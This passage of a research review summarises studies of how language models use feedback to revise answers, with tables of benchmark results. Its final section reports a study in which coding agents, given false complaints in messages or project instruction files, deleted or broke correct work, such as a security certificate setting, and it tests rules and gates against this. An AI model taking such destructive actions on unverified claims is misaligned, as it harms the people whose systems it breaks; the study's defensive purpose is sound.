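| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but fail to identify what to fix. Given only the checklist of criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved about 70% as much as it did when told exactly which criteria it had failed.

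However, besides helping a model find its errors, the checklist shows it how its answer will be graded. Most of the checklists were based on reference answers, so a criterion may give away part of the answer. As with Self-Refine's weak first prompts, a fairer test would give the model this information before its first answer.

In a further test, models received only half of the criteria as feedback. They fixed most of the problems the feedback covered but made little progress on the others.

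The model with the best first answers is not always the best at using feedback. GPT-5 started well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and finished 19 points behind it. A cap on the models' output length may have contributed.

### Tools that lower accuracy

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared complete self-correction methods, averaging the results over several models. It used the same questions for every method, about 100 from each set, but the methods differed in their prompts and steps as well as their feedback.

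Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failures, comes closest to a controlled comparison because the researchers ran it with and without tools. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 86.5% without self-correction. Reflexion lowered it to 67.6% without tools and raised it to 89.9% with them.

Tools did not always help. CRITIC, Gou and colleagues' tool-based method, lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 77.5%. RATT, another method that draws on outside sources, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 79.6%, a difference small enough to be noise. These averages can't show whether the tools returned poor information or the models misused good information.

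With step-by-step reasoning and no revision, the models scored 92.0% on GSM8K, higher than with any of the four tool-based methods. On HumanEval, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 72.7% to 60.1%, while the search-based method RARR raised it to 77.4%.

### Critiques written with the answer in view

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback designed to be nearly perfect. A model attempted a problem, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained what had gone wrong. A filter hid the final answer from the model. The model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context, for up to ten attempts in total.

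Detailed critiques helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with them, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But on all nine sets of problems, every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had acted on all the valid feedback. On AIME, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points short, or about five to seven problems out of 30.

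In some of these failures, the models kept returning to one or two MMLU options that they had already been told were wrong. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that tried a different one each time would answer every question correctly within four attempts.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had wrong at the end. Depending on the problem set and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to faulty feedback, which accounted for as much as 31% of the errors on one set, so access to the right answer evidently doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the mistake.

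The researchers call these failures "resistance", which may suggest stubbornness where the model simply lacks the skill. With feedback, both Claude models became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model got above 20% when it had to multiply the digits by the rules of base 16. The critiques were also less reliable on the base-16 task, but the models fell short even after the researchers allowed for that.

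Forcing the models to try new answers raised their accuracy, but it still fell short of the target. At each attempt, the researchers drew 25 answers, discarded those the model had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. They found no clear link between the remaining shortfall and the models' confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

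### Feedback that is complete and exact

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed the remaining doubt about the feedback by using requirements that a program can check. A text might need exactly 120 words, a certain word in a certain position, or five sentences without a forbidden word. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the text still broke and, for length, how many words to add or remove. The same program decided whether the final text passed. Nineteen models each attempted 480 tasks of each type, with up to eight revisions per task.

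| Tasks completed (%) | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

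These scores include first drafts that needed no revision, so a model that writes better drafts has an advantage. To remove that advantage, the researchers had pairs of models revise the same drafts on 240 of the length tasks, and large gaps remained. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B completed 85.4% of the tasks and GLM-4 itself completed 8.3%. The two models are almost the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference.

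The researchers also measured how much a text's length changed when the feedback asked for a specific change. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words and add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request from removing 10 words to adding 20.

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened in 84.8% of failed runs on length, 78.7% on required words and 90.2% on combined rules. In about half or more of the failed runs of each type, the last three drafts were identical.

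Models may repeat themselves partly because their old drafts remain in context. The researchers took 203 runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had got stuck, deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the task, the current draft and its feedback. The models became 42 to 49 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round. But the final success rate rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5.0 points for GLM-4, to 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made the repetition worse.

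### Weak and strong revisers

A better verifier helps more when the model can fix most of the errors it catches. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of a model's wrong answers. If the model fixes 20% of those, it corrects 16% of all its wrong answers, and a perfect verifier would raise that only to 20%. If the model fixes 99% of those, it corrects 79% of all its wrong answers, and a perfect verifier would raise that to 99%.

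A developer with a weak model may therefore gain more from replacing the reviser than from improving the feedback. The replacement can be another small model, as the results with GLM-4's drafts show. A repeated draft is an easy-to-detect sign that it is time to switch revisers. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, runs with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, although this doesn't prove that it caused the failures.

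Strong models are more often limited by finding the error than by fixing it, at least on short, well-defined work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six recent models reviewed short programs. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, their proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1% of reviews, or 85.1% on the programs with the strictest tests.

This finding may not apply to all tasks. Changing the length of a paragraph requires no new idea, whereas solving a hard maths problem may require one even after a critique has identified the faulty step. None of these studies repeated the *Feedback Friction* experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so these models' near-perfect scores on word counts don't show that they would reach the target on AIME.

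### When the feedback is wrong

A model that acts on every correction will also act on mistaken ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to a user's beliefs. Earlier studies mostly examined what models wrote in conversation. In a 2026 study, models agreed with claims they had internally registered as false.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, examined what agents do after such a complaint. Each of their 365 tasks began with correct work, which the agent had either just finished or inherited with a record of the reasons for it. A message or project file then contained a false claim that this work had caused a problem. The agent couldn't reach the system that held the facts needed to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. A program then replayed later events, such as visits to a website, to see whether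 the agent had broken anything.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error and asked the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate was available and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider's records.

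Across 14 models running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The experiment with exact feedback also included four of these models.

| | Tasks completed with exact feedback (%) | Runs in which a false complaint led to damage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 19.7 |
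| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.0 | 37.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed correct feedback almost equally well, but GPT-5.6 Sol did damage more than twice as often after a false complaint. A test that uses only correct feedback would not show this difference.

The difference affects the corruption rate. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its verifier wrongly flags 4% of the right answers. If the model makes 48.2% of those flagged answers wrong, as GPT-5.6 Sol did here, the corruption rate is 1.9%, and revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more than 37% of wrong answers. If the model makes 12.5% of them wrong, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, the corruption rate is 0.5% and the threshold falls to 9.5%.

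Agents should break correct work less often in most loops than in this test, because Mao and colleagues deliberately chose complaints that the agent could not check. In the ExeCRE experiment, GPT-5.2 could compare the criticism with the task description, and it usually kept its correct programs despite frequent misleading feedback.

Recognising the evidence often did not prevent damage. In 59% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence supporting the existing work. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then made the change. Complaints were especially effective when they came from a file of project instructions. In 39.7% of those runs, the agent accepted the claim and made the destructive change.

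The coding agent used to run the model also affected the results. Grok 4.5 caused damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, although it overlooked the evidence about equally often in both.

Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together had done damage in 41.9% of runs:

- A written rule told the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it could check. Damage fell to 13.2%.
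- A gate in the software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. Damage fell to 11.9%.
- A version of the gate became active only when the agent's recent messages suggested that it had accepted a false complaint or ignored evidence. Damage fell to 10.8%.

Every complaint in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The figures therefore don't measure how often the safeguards would block a justified repair. When the agent can't access the evidence, a user can get a complaint past the gate only by confirming it, whether the complaint is real or mistaken.
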